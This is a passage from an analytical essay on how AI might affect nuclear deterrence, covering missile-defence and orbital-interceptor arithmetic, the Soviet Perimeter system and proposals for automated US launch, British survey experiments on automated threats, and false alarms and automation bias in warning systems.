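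Decoys largely undo this. If each of the 10 warheads travels with one convincing decoy, the interceptors face 20 objects, and the chance that at least one warhead arrives rises from 28 to about 86 per cent. Saturation, or sending more warheads than the defence has shots, works even if every interceptor hits. One submarine that the first strike missed could fire 60 warheads and get at least 16 past a system with 44 shots.

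### Golden Dome and interceptors in orbit

The Trump administration's Golden Dome programme is meant to go far beyond 44 interceptors, partly by putting weapons in orbit. These weapons do not exist yet (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, September 2026). In November the programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said work was continuing with money already committed (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (Waterman, 2026) gives an expected price of $1 trillion. Winter-Levy mentions about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

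The first phase has narrower aims, which Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* describes as deterring both a strike meant to kill American leaders and a limited attack by a rogue state. Protecting leaders would help the United States to order retaliation, so this phase might do more to deter a first strike on America than to enable an American one.

Weapons in orbit are attractive because they could hit a missile before it releases its warheads and decoys. Stein, Lewis and Lair, in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a 2026 report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, modelled how many such interceptors the United States would need. The distance an interceptor can cover in time is roughly:

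reach = interceptor speed × (missile burn time − release time)

Release time is how long the system takes to detect a launch, judge it hostile and fire. One of China's silo-based missiles probably burns for about 190 seconds. If the release time is 30 seconds, an interceptor that travels at 4 km per second has 160 seconds to fly and can reach 640 km.

Interceptor satellites in low orbit constantly circle the Earth, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far away to reach a given launch site's missiles. The number needed falls with the square of each interceptor's reach and rises in proportion to the number of missiles launched from one place. Defending against China's densest silo field, which has 110 silos, would take several thousand interceptors under the model's most optimistic assumptions and tens of thousands under less optimistic ones. Stopping just four North Korean missiles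 of a hypothetical fast-burning type would take more than 5,000. For comparison, SpaceX's Starlink, the largest satellite network, has about 10,500 satellites. The model assumes only one shot at each missile, and about a fifth of the satellites would need replacing every year.

AI could shorten the release time. Cutting it from 45 seconds to 15 would extend the reach against the Chinese missile from 580 to 700 km and reduce the number of interceptors needed by almost a third. But at 15 seconds nobody would have time to decide, and Stein and colleagues warn that the system might attack a peaceful space launch.

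The other side could more than cancel the gain by building missiles that burn out faster. At a burn time of 100 seconds, an interceptor's reach falls from 700 to 340 km, and the attacker needs over four times as many interceptors. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that such a missile would need to weigh only about 5 per cent more. The other side could also launch cheap unarmed rockets to use up the interceptors, or destroy some of them to open gaps in the network. A study from the same year put the cost advantage of small anti-satellite weapons over undefended interceptors at about 40 to 1, though the weapons Russia and China have since tested probably cost much more than those in the study.

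### Could AI make defence cheaper than retaliation?

The cost-exchange ratio is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other side spends. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defending side must spend ten dollars for every dollar spent on missiles, and the side with the missiles wins the spending contest. He thinks this is why missile defence has never threatened nuclear deterrence.

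He argues that a large lead in AI could reverse the ratio. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design, testing, paperwork and systems integration in aerospace, and cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth. The leading country's costs would fall while its rival's stayed the same. The leading country could then afford the satellites, drones and interceptors that a disarming strike requires.

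A tenfold cut would not by itself reverse the ratio in Pimpale's example, because it would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. He illustrates the reversal with a $100,000 interceptor, a hundredfold cut. If the attacker needs four interceptors to be confident of stopping one warhead, it would pay four dollars for every dollar its rival spends even at equal prices.

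The tenfold figure is also hard to get from Pimpale's own evidence. In the accounts he uses, from the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, production and operations make up 31 to 51 per cent of spending, and the rest goes on research, development and administration. If AI made research, development and administration free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, production costs would have to fall by 70 to 80 per cent as well. Pimpale answers that purchased parts are expensive for the same reasons. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000 yet contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. So a tenfold cut is possible, but only if AI also greatly reduces suppliers' costs.

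Silo construction limits how much cheaper ground-based interceptors could become. Pimpale forecasts that the cost of an interceptor could fall from $70 million to $3 million, but its silo costs $21 million and would not get much cheaper. The combined cost would fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than fourfold, unless several interceptors shared a silo.

Pimpale estimates that 100,000 space-based interceptors would cost about $20 billion, half for hardware and half for launch. At the prices Stein and colleagues use, $1.3 million per interceptor and about $4,200 per kilogram for launch, the same 100,000 one-tonne satellites would cost about $550 billion. Most of the difference comes from the launch price. Pimpale assumes that reusable rockets will bring it down to $100 per kilogram, which depends more on SpaceX's engineering than on any national lead in AI.

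The simple ratio understates his case in one respect, because the interceptors only have to stop the missiles that a first strike misses. Suppose the strike destroys 95 per cent of the victim's missiles. The victim must then buy 20 missiles, for $20 million, to add one survivor. At four interceptors per missile, stopping that survivor costs the attacker $40 million at the original price but only $4 million after a tenfold cut. The cost ratio goes from two to one against the attacker to five to one in its favour, not counting the weapons it needs to destroy the other 19. This advantage depends on the first strike reliably destroying the new missiles, so it disappears if the victim puts them on submarines that survive.

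### Winter-Levy and Lalwani's replies

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI will improve missile defence but still expect retaliation to get through. The retaliating side can add decoys, fire many missiles together, attack from unexpected directions, use manoeuvring hypersonic weapons or strike the defences themselves. Several of these measures are cheap, and a country does not need the best AI to use them. If AI made interceptors ten times cheaper but each warhead came with nine convincing decoys, the defender would need ten times as many interceptors, and protecting a city would cost about the same.

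They also stress that missile defences take years to build and that rivals can watch the work. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post that takes the prospect of superhuman AI seriously, calls the Trump administration's three-year estimate for Golden Dome generous. Pimpale similarly allows three to five years for the interceptors and agrees that nobody could hide them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the rival could adapt in that time, but Pimpale thinks the leader's engineers would answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could field the next.

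Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles and is meant to explode off an enemy coast. Winter-Levy also raises the possibility of smuggling in nuclear weapons, and compares this to Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields with weapons it had sneaked deep into Russia.

Pimpale regards Poseidon as the least credible of the threats, because nobody outside Russia has confirmed that it works, it can hit only coastal targets, and a first strike might sink the submarines that carry it. These doubts are reasonable, and Poseidon is also slow. Even at 100 km/h, a torpedo would take more than two days to travel 5,000 km, which would give the attacker time to hunt for it. But it does not have to be reliable to deter. If missile defence had eliminated the risk from missiles,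 a 5 per cent chance that one torpedo reached New York would still exceed the 1 per cent threshold. Smuggled bombs are less convincing as a standing deterrent, because each one the defender plants abroad adds to the risk that the other side discovers one, which could lead to war.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani judge that deterrence will probably hold. On present evidence, that seems right for Russia and China, but it is less certain for a country with a small arsenal, because interceptors that fail against 20 warheads might stop five.

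### If AI advances very fast

According to Winter-Levy, the danger depends on how quickly AI progress turns into military advantage compared with how quickly threatened states adapt. If AI systems went from below human ability to far above it within months, these states could fall behind, and a disarming strike could look possible for a time.

The reply about countermeasures would be weakened most. A country that suddenly became much better at analysing the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects would show no outward sign of it, so its rival would not know to add decoys or improve camouflage. Similarly, the rival would not know to defend against a new way into its command network. Only the precautions it already took routinely would still protect it.

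Construction time would be a more lasting obstacle. At 17.5 tonnes per launch, putting 100,000 one-tonne interceptors into orbit would take about 5,700 flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, or more than 15 a day for a year. Larger rockets and automated factories could shorten the work but not hide it, though a rival that saw the interceptors going up might still be unable to respond in time. Pimpale's forecast requires only that the leader keep a lead of several years, without a sudden leap in AI.

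A very fast advance might therefore give the leading country much better tools for finding weapons and disrupting orders well before it had defenses that could stop the weapons it missed. Until then, it would rely on interceptors much like today's, which would almost certainly let through at least one of 20 warheads. Its armed forces would also have to test the new systems, rewrite their plans and persuade a president to rely on the systems. Winter-Levy expects all of this to happen more slowly than the technology advances.

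The forum post draws a less comforting conclusion, that nuclear weapons only buy time. China could use that time to improve its AI and rebuild its deterrent. Russia, which has almost no capacity to compete in AI, might fall further behind each year.

States may act before they know whether the threat is real. Winter-Levy warns that a government that fears for its deterrent might drive its missile trucks faster, send fewer signals to its forces or let more junior officers decide whether to launch. Each of these measures would make retaliation harder to prevent and an accident more likely.

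## Does automatic launch make retaliation more credible?

A first strike can prevent retaliation even if many of the victim's weapons survive. The victim's leaders may be dead, unable to reach their forces, or unwilling to fire. They threatened retaliation to prevent an attack, and once it has happened, firing back would kill millions of people without saving those already killed.

Soviet leaders rehearsed the decision to retaliate in a 1972 command exercise. They heard a briefing on an imagined American attack that killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 per cent of the country's industry. A general who was present recalled that Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when the time came to push a button, and asked the defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. This account appears in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials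 Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). An attacker might wonder whether such a leader would give the order in a real war.

Automatic launch could solve all three problems. Suppose a country's weapons have a 60 per cent chance of surviving a first strike and reaching their targets if someone orders them to fire. Its leaders have a 50 per cent chance of surviving and staying in contact with their forces, and an 80 per cent chance of choosing to retaliate if they can. The probability of retaliation is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 24 per cent. A machine that sent the order 95 per cent of the time would raise it to 0.6 × 0.95, or 57 per cent.

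The machine would make no difference in calm times, when 24 per cent is already well above the earlier threshold of about 1 per cent, but it could be decisive in a severe crisis, when the threshold is about 50 per cent. It would do little for a country whose weapons were unlikely to survive.

### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union built the best-known system of this kind, called Perimeter and nicknamed Dead Hand. The journalist Nicholas Thompson described how it worked in a *Wired* article quoted in Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), and Schwartz and Horowitz give a matching account:

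1. A senior official switched the system on during a crisis. Until then it lay semi-dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If they found one, the system checked whether its communications links to the leadership still worked.
4. If the links were dead, the system transferred the authority to launch to a crew in a protected bunker.
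5. The crew could then launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles.

People therefore controlled the first and last steps. The automatic step between them determined who had the authority to launch, and the crew decided whether to use it. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) puts three officers in the bunker, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson, describes one man with a launch button.

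David Hoffman, who wrote a history of Perimeter, called its crew "the so-called human firewall" in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. He said people disagree about whether the officers would have released the rockets without hesitation, as their training required, or deliberated first. If they might have refused, Perimeter allowed retaliation even after the leaders had been killed, but only reduced the risk that someone would be unwilling to carry it out.

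*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), the article that revealed the system to the public, describes a much smaller role for the crew. It draws on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. In Blair's account, the general staff activated a radio station by sending it part of the codes that unlock the missiles. If the station's instruments then registered nuclear explosions and a loss of contact, it composed a launch order by itself and sent it to command rockets as far as 600 miles away. The rockets fired automatically and, during their 30-minute flight, transmitted orders to the missiles, bypassing the local crews. The station needed only a small crew to carry out "certain mechanical procedures".

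Blair also described a test of the relay on 13 November 1984, in which a Soviet command rocket passed a launch order to an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan. The missile was fired 40 minutes after the rocket. American intelligence tracked both and saw nothing unusual.

A month before Blair's article appeared, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov gave a different account in an interview recorded in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). His team had designed a trigger that used seismic, light and radiation sensors and would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or out of contact. The director of his institute and the Communist Party secretary for military industry both approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, apparently while he was chief of the general staff, then rejected it on a trusted general's advice, and Surikov said the trigger "was never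 realized".

Surikov had little reason to play down his own invention, so his testimony is evidence against the claim that the system was fully automatic, although the record of it rests on the interviewer's notes. Most likely, the command rockets worked as Blair described, but the crew decided whether to fire them. If so, the one government known to have come close to fully automatic nuclear retaliation rejected it.

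The United States relied on people for the same purpose. Blair describes "pre-delegation", under which senior commanders had advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions were nearly the same as Perimeter's. Versions of this arrangement existed from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s.

### What a secret system can do

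In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that automatically answers any nuclear attack but doesn't tell the Americans in time, which defeats its purpose. The real Soviet Union kept its own system, Perimeter, secret too. Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), says Soviet officials feared the Americans would find a way to disable it. He found another reason more interesting: "they also built the system to deter themselves". Hoffman similarly says the system was meant to relieve the pressure on ageing leaders, not to deter the United States.

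A leader who is warned of an attack and expects to die within minutes has to choose between firing on a signal that may be false and perhaps losing the chance to fire. With Perimeter switched on, the leader could wait, because the bunker crew could still retaliate if the attack was real.

In an interview, Surikov said that well-informed Soviet leaders did not believe their missiles and communications could survive an attack well enough for an effective response. They preferred to strike first, and saw launching during the attack as a much less attractive fallback. His account suggests that Perimeter gave them some reason to hold back.

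A secret system can make its owner less likely to fire by mistake, but it can't strengthen deterrence, which depends on how likely the attacker thinks retaliation is. If the Soviet Union had used Perimeter after an American first strike, the retaliation would have surprised American leaders who might have been deterred if they had known about the system.

### The case for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) worried mainly that a president would have too little time to decide. Ballistic missiles already leave little time, and a RAND engineer they quote thinks a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might give as little as six minutes' warning.

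They considered three other remedies, found drawbacks in all three and proposed a fourth. The United States could rebuild its forces to ride out a surprise attack, for example by putting its land-based missiles on trucks and trains. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could station fast weapons near its rivals until they felt equally threatened and agreed to arms control. Under the fourth remedy, the president would choose responses in advance, and software would detect an attack, select the matching response and order it.

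*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes how an automatic launch system could work. Soon after taking office, a president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the warning process and remind the president of the closest matching response. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming strike to a chosen response and carry it out. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary, which would avoid the problem of secrecy.

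Lowther and McGiffin's system would automate launch on warning. It would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons and, as Field points out, might fire before any of them had landed. A false alarm from the sensors could then be enough to start a war, whereas Perimeter also required a human crew, a loss of contact and signs of a nuclear explosion.

Lowther and McGiffin's main safeguard is to have several algorithms of different designs check each piece of evidence, and to involve a person if they disagree. Suppose there are three, and each has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking some ambiguous event for an attack. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three make the mistake is one in a million. But if each recognises 95 per cent of real attacks, all three will recognise only about 86 per cent of them. The other 14 per cent go to a person, who may be dead or out of contact in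 the situation a dead hand is designed for. The errors might not be independent, because all three would rely on many of the same sensors and learn from similar simulations.

### Replies to the proposal

In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) argues that new Russian weapons have changed little. The Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile but slower over a long flight, so it would give the president more time. Cruise missiles launched from submarines off the coast could surprise Washington, as they could during the Cold War. O'Brien thinks Russia developed these weapons to get past missile defences.

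This argument is convincing about the Avangard but less so about cruise missiles, since an old threat can still be serious. A president might have only a few minutes to decide. Horowitz gives a better reply in an interview with Field. If American submarines can retaliate hours or days later, the government can tolerate some variation in how quickly an attack arrives. Lowther and McGiffin object that a second strike means accepting that a first strike has already killed many Americans. But automatic launch wouldn't stop the incoming warheads, only allow more of the silo-based missiles to launch before the warheads destroyed them.

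O'Brien also doubts that software could understand a nuclear crisis. Lowther and McGiffin concede that learning is harder for such a system than for a program that plays the board game Go, because that program can practise endlessly. O'Brien adds that a Go player can always see every piece. In a crisis, an enemy has good reason to feed American sensors false information, and fighting may destroy the sensors and the networks that carry their data. A system that treats lost communications as evidence of a nuclear attack could mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one.

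He thinks AI would be better used to sort intelligence. In 1962, the United States photographed the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis. During the crisis, American commanders had planned to bomb and invade Cuba without using this evidence that warheads might already be there. Software that connected the photographs sooner would have helped the president without making any decisions for him.

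O'Brien suggests keeping the president in command by other means, such as mobile command posts, backup communications, in-flight refuelling for the next Air Force One and British-style letters of last resort. In the example above, raising the chance that leaders survive and stay in contact from 50 to 90 per cent would increase the probability of retaliation from 24 to about 43 per cent. That is more than half the gain from automatic launch, without the risk that software starts a war by itself.

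American plans do not include the proposal. The Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* notes that more automation was not listed as a specific goal of an overhaul of the command system, which the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2019 would cost $77 billion over ten years. But equipment such as launch-detection radars already used automation, and many of the proposed systems, including software to judge an enemy's intentions, would use more.

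### Making a threat by giving up control

Schwartz and Horowitz explain the appeal of automation with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then knows that only they can prevent a crash. A nuclear threat, like a driver's promise not to swerve, is hard to believe because carrying it out would be disastrous for both sides. Automation could make the threat more believable by removing the chance to reconsider. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter's remark that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

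The tactic works only if the opponent knows about the machine, believes it is on and expects it to stay on. Lowther and McGiffin's design is weak on the last condition, because a president who can turn on automatic mode can also turn it off. In a long dispute, an opponent could keep up the pressure and wait for the president to do so. The weakness matters less in a first strike aimed at the leadership, because an attack that killed the president might also kill the only person able to turn the system off.

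It would be difficult to convince an opponent that an automatic launch system existed. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that no government would publish the software, since an enemy might find a flaw in it. Leaders dislike giving up control over important decisions, so others may assume they haven't. They also have a reason to bluff, because a leader whose claim was believed would get the benefits of automation without the danger. A public announcement would add some credibility by putting the leader's reputation at stake, and the other side's spies might confirm the claim. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim would be more believable if it came from an autocrat known to distrust the army, or from a government that was losing a war.

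They argue that a state doesn't have to be certain about an automated threat to take it seriously. How far that is true depends on the opponent. In the example above, the probability of retaliation is 24 per cent without the machine and 57 per cent with it. An attacker that sees a 10 per cent chance that the machine is real and switched on would put the probability of retaliation at about 27 per cent. The attacker would have to be about 80 per cent sure of the machine to reach the crisis threshold of about 50 per cent. A rumoured dead hand therefore adds only a little to deterrence in a crisis.

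### Three experiments in Britain

No government has used automated launch to threaten another, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with surveys. They asked British respondents to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces in Estonia.

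In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and a computer "rather than Putin" would have the final say. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they also confirmed that the system was switched on.

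Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, and said whether they supported crossing it. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the ordinary one.

| Sample | What each person saw | Estimated chance of nuclear use | Support for crossing the red line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | One threat | 12.3 points higher | Lower |
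| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | One threat, with milder wording | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant |
| 117 Members of Parliament (MPs), October 2024 | Both threats, in random order | No significant difference, about 39% for each | About 9 points lower |

In the first sample, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed crossing the red line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not. Overall support for crossing it still ranged from 42 to 47 per cent. Respondents also thought an accidental Russian launch was over 13 percentage points more likely with the automated system.

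The second experiment left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might well include a human override. The automated threat still seemed more likely to lead to nuclear use, but the researchers could no longer be confident that it made people more willing to back down. This suggests that the strong wording of those sentences caused some of the earlier increase in willingness, though chance could also explain the difference.

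The MPs' answers are the most puzzling, because they were less willing to cross the red line when a machine was in charge, yet thought nuclear use equally likely in both cases and an accident no more likely with the machine. According to the theory, automation makes people back down because it makes the threat more believable, but this sample does not support that link.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the machine, and so more cautious, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The study's design may also have contributed, because each MP saw both threats, which draws attention to the difference between them. However, Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that finds such designs reliable.

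*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes another group, which saw only an ambiguous threat. Both explicit threats were more believable and more effective than the ambiguous one. Compared with the ambiguous threat, the automated one also increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, so a government that made such threats might end up with better-armed opponents.

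### What the experiments imply about retaliation

The scenario tests coercion during an invasion, with Russia threatening to use nuclear weapons first against opponents who would be using only conventional ones. The experiments measure whether people think a machine is more likely than a person to carry out a threat. They can't measure what automation adds when leaders are dead or cut off, which is its main purpose after a first strike, because Putin is alive and in contact with his forces throughout.

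That question probably matters more in the Estonian case. Carrying out the threat could be suicidal for Putin, so there is good reason to doubt he would. A leader whose country has already suffered a nuclear attack has much less to lose, and most attackers would expect that leader to order retaliation if able. Automatic launch would therefore add less credibility to the threat of retaliation.

The results suggest that automation can make a nuclear threat somewhat more believable to ordinary people who are told the system is definitely on. The evidence is weaker for politicians, and there is no direct evidence about a president or general planning a first strike. Even if the 12-point rise applied to retaliation, it would change the decision in a severe crisis only if the attacker would otherwise put the probability of retaliation between about 38 and 50 per cent.

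The experiments are stronger evidence of a different danger, that a government might automate nuclear threats to protect a conquest. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend a treaty against automated launch, though they concede compliance might be impossible to verify. They also think nuclear states should strengthen their second-strike forces, partly because a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has the most reason to automate.

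### Weapons that can only retaliate

The machine in the Estonian scenario would use nuclear weapons first. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider machines that would prevent their owner from using them first. They worry that the United States might gain such a large lead in AI that its rivals attack to stop it. One of their more speculative remedies is Eric Drexler's (1987) active shield, a weapon that can fire only after it detects an enemy attack. Perimeter had a similar trigger, but Soviet leaders could still launch the same missiles first through the normal chain of command.

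A believable lock of this kind would reduce the other side's fear of attack. With the figures used earlier, if a government's estimate of the chance of attack fell from 50 to 25 per cent, the probability of retaliation needed to deter it would fall from about 50 to about 26 per cent. A lock could therefore help even if rivals only partly trusted it. Patell and Guest likewise argue that a complete guarantee may be unnecessary.

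The locks would have to cover most of the arsenal. If the United States locked 90 per cent of its 3,700 warheads, it would still have 370 unlocked, about six for every North Korean warhead. Rivals would also need to know that it was not secretly building unlocked replacements. Inspectors can count the weapons they are shown, but proving that no others exist would require much more intrusive inspections. Patell and Guest describe the same difficulty with AI systems, where rivals would have to check the known models and also rule out secret data centres.

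Even if inspectors could examine a weapon, it would be hard for them to verify that its lock worked. They would have to study its software and sensors closely, which might teach them how to defeat it, and the owner could change the software after they left. Many nuclear weapons already have electronic locks, called permissive action links, that prevent unauthorised use. Locking a weapon is therefore practical, but these locks restrict individuals, and the government as a whole can still unlock its weapons whenever it likes.

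Both sides would have reasons to deceive an active shield. The owner could fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons for a first strike. An attacker could try to hide a real attack so that the weapons stayed locked. If a force would otherwise have a 90 per cent chance of retaliating, and the attacker had a 30 per cent chance of keeping its weapons locked, the chance of retaliation would fall to 63 per cent. Patell and Guest add that each government would push for rules that it secretly knew how to cheat.

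Geofencing is a simpler restriction that would be harder to fool. It disables a weapon outside a permitted area, so the software only has to determine the weapon's location. Patell and Guest give the example of an American Minuteman III missile that disables itself on entering an adversary's airspace. But this would also prevent the missile from retaliating against that adversary. Geofencing is better suited to weapons that defend a country's own territory.

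Patell and Guest's other automatic mechanism would punish a first strike instead of blocking it. If sensors detected that the United States had struck first, the system would lock or destroy valuable American assets, for instance by cutting the power to important military data centres. Like the nuclear taboo, this penalty might discourage a preventive strike but would do little to stop a frightened government from striking preemptively. It would also give an enemy a reason to fake an American first strike, and a heavier penalty would strengthen that incentive.

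## What human control prevents, and where it fails

Automatic launch removes a person's chance to refuse to retaliate, but it also removes the chance to recognize a false alarm. Recognizing a false alarm matters most to a government that plans to launch on warning, because it must decide while its only evidence is sensor data.

### Deciding before the warheads land

Sarah Mineiro, a CSIS associate, argued in the think tank's *PONI Live Debate* (2025) that AI could give leaders more time to decide by identifying missiles and working out their flight paths faster. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) similarly suggests that faster detection could let leaders deliberate instead of making a snap judgement.

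Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. If detecting the launch, checking the data and reaching the president take eight minutes, and sending an order and firing take another seven, the president has 15 minutes to decide. Cutting the first eight minutes to four would give the president 19, but a missile from a submarine ten minutes away would still leave no time to decide. But Horowitz also writes that if AI speeds up conventional war, governments may fear losing before they can decide anything, and so adopt launch on warning or let commanders fire on their own authority.

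### Petrov's alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. He correctly told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. The satellites were built to detect the heat of missile engines, but had most likely detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

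*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) gives two reasons for Petrov's doubt. Five missiles were suspiciously few for a surprise attack, and Soviet ground radars had not detected them. In the CSIS debate, Scharre added that Petrov knew the satellite system was new and expected new technology to break.

Horowitz thinks a nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is hard to know, because Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and act on it. But they would have had only minutes to decide, and a duty officer's confirmation would have removed one of their best reasons to hesitate.

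Scharre argued that an AI system in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was trained to do, without understanding the wider situation. This is only partly convincing, because engineers could easily write a rule that treats five missiles with no radar confirmation as a probable error. But an enemy that learned of the rule could open with a small attack, and it is much harder to train a system to discount its own output because the system is new.

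### Why most alarms are false

Petrov's doubts were also statistically sound. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and produces one false alarm every 1,000 days. Over a million days there would be about ten real attacks and 1,000 false alarms, so an alarm would mean a real attack only about 1 per cent of the time. Attacks are so rare that false alarms greatly outnumber them, even though the system is accurate.

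A second sensor with the same error rates makes a warning much more reliable if its errors are independent of the first's. Both would give false alarms on the same day only once in a million days, so if both report an attack, the attack is real about 91 per cent of the time. If the two false alarms also had to fall within the same half hour, the figure would rise to about 99.8 per cent.

| Situation | Chance that the attack is real |
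| --- | --- |
| Calm, one sensor | 1% |
| Calm, one sensor with a tenth as many false alarms | 9% |
| Calm, two independent sensors agree on the same day | 91% |
| Calm, two sensors agree, but a tenth of false alarms affect both | 9% |
| Severe crisis (1 in 100 daily chance of attack), one sensor | 91% |

The fourth row shows that two matching alarms are little better than one if a tenth of one sensor's false alarms also trip the other, for example because they share software. American officers already want two kinds of sensor to agree, and Depp and Scharre suggest doing the same with AI by using two systems with different algorithms and training data.

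False alarms are most dangerous in a crisis, as the last row shows. Officers should almost certainly dismiss such an alarm in calm times, but leaders who believe there is a 1 in 100 chance of attack that day would judge the same alarm 91 per cent likely to be real. If they have overestimated the chance of attack tenfold, the true likelihood is about 50 per cent. Even if 91 per cent is correct, a government that fires has a 9 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

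AI might reduce false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force to judge from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or look for odd readings that suggest a faulty sensor. This last check would have been particularly useful to Petrov.

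Engineers would find it difficult to prove that such a system worked. They could not confirm a rate of one false alarm every 10,000 days, or about 27 years, by running the system for a year or two, so they would have to rely on simulations. A system that correctly identifies a missile launch may still be unable to distinguish an attack from a test. Agahi argues that this judgement requires knowledge of the political and military situation.

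### Automation bias and the West Point experiment

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can keep people from catching the machine's mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence systems shot down two friendly aircraft, although humans were in the loop both times. Depp and Scharre say the operators did not fully understand the highly automated system and were not effectively in control of it.

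*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested whether future officers are prone to this bias. In May 2025, the researchers surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, the cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

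The comparison group was 702 members of the public who had taken the same test in a 2022 survey of nine countries. Like the cadets, they were young and had attended university.

The main results come from the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds, compared with 9 per cent for the public. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

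Cadets also paid more attention than the public to whether the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the public responded about equally to both.

This result is encouraging for armed forces that want to use AI, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets knew more about AI and scored 77 per cent in the practice rounds, compared with the public's 52 per cent. The two groups also took the test three years apart. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for several of these differences but acknowledge that they cannot prove what caused the result.

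Cadets and the public were equally prone to the opposite error, failing to change their answers after correct AI advice in about 44 to 45 per cent of rounds. Some may have distrusted the machine, while others may have been confident in their first answer. In a missile warning centre, the equivalent error would be to dismiss a real attack. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the crew had rejected a correct identification by the ship's computer system.

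A warning officer has a harder task than the cadets did, because the officer cannot check an alarm by looking at the missiles. If a false alarm came every 1,000 days and officers accepted 8 per cent of them, they would pass one on about every 34 years. Senior commanders could still reject it, but they might be relying on the same data.

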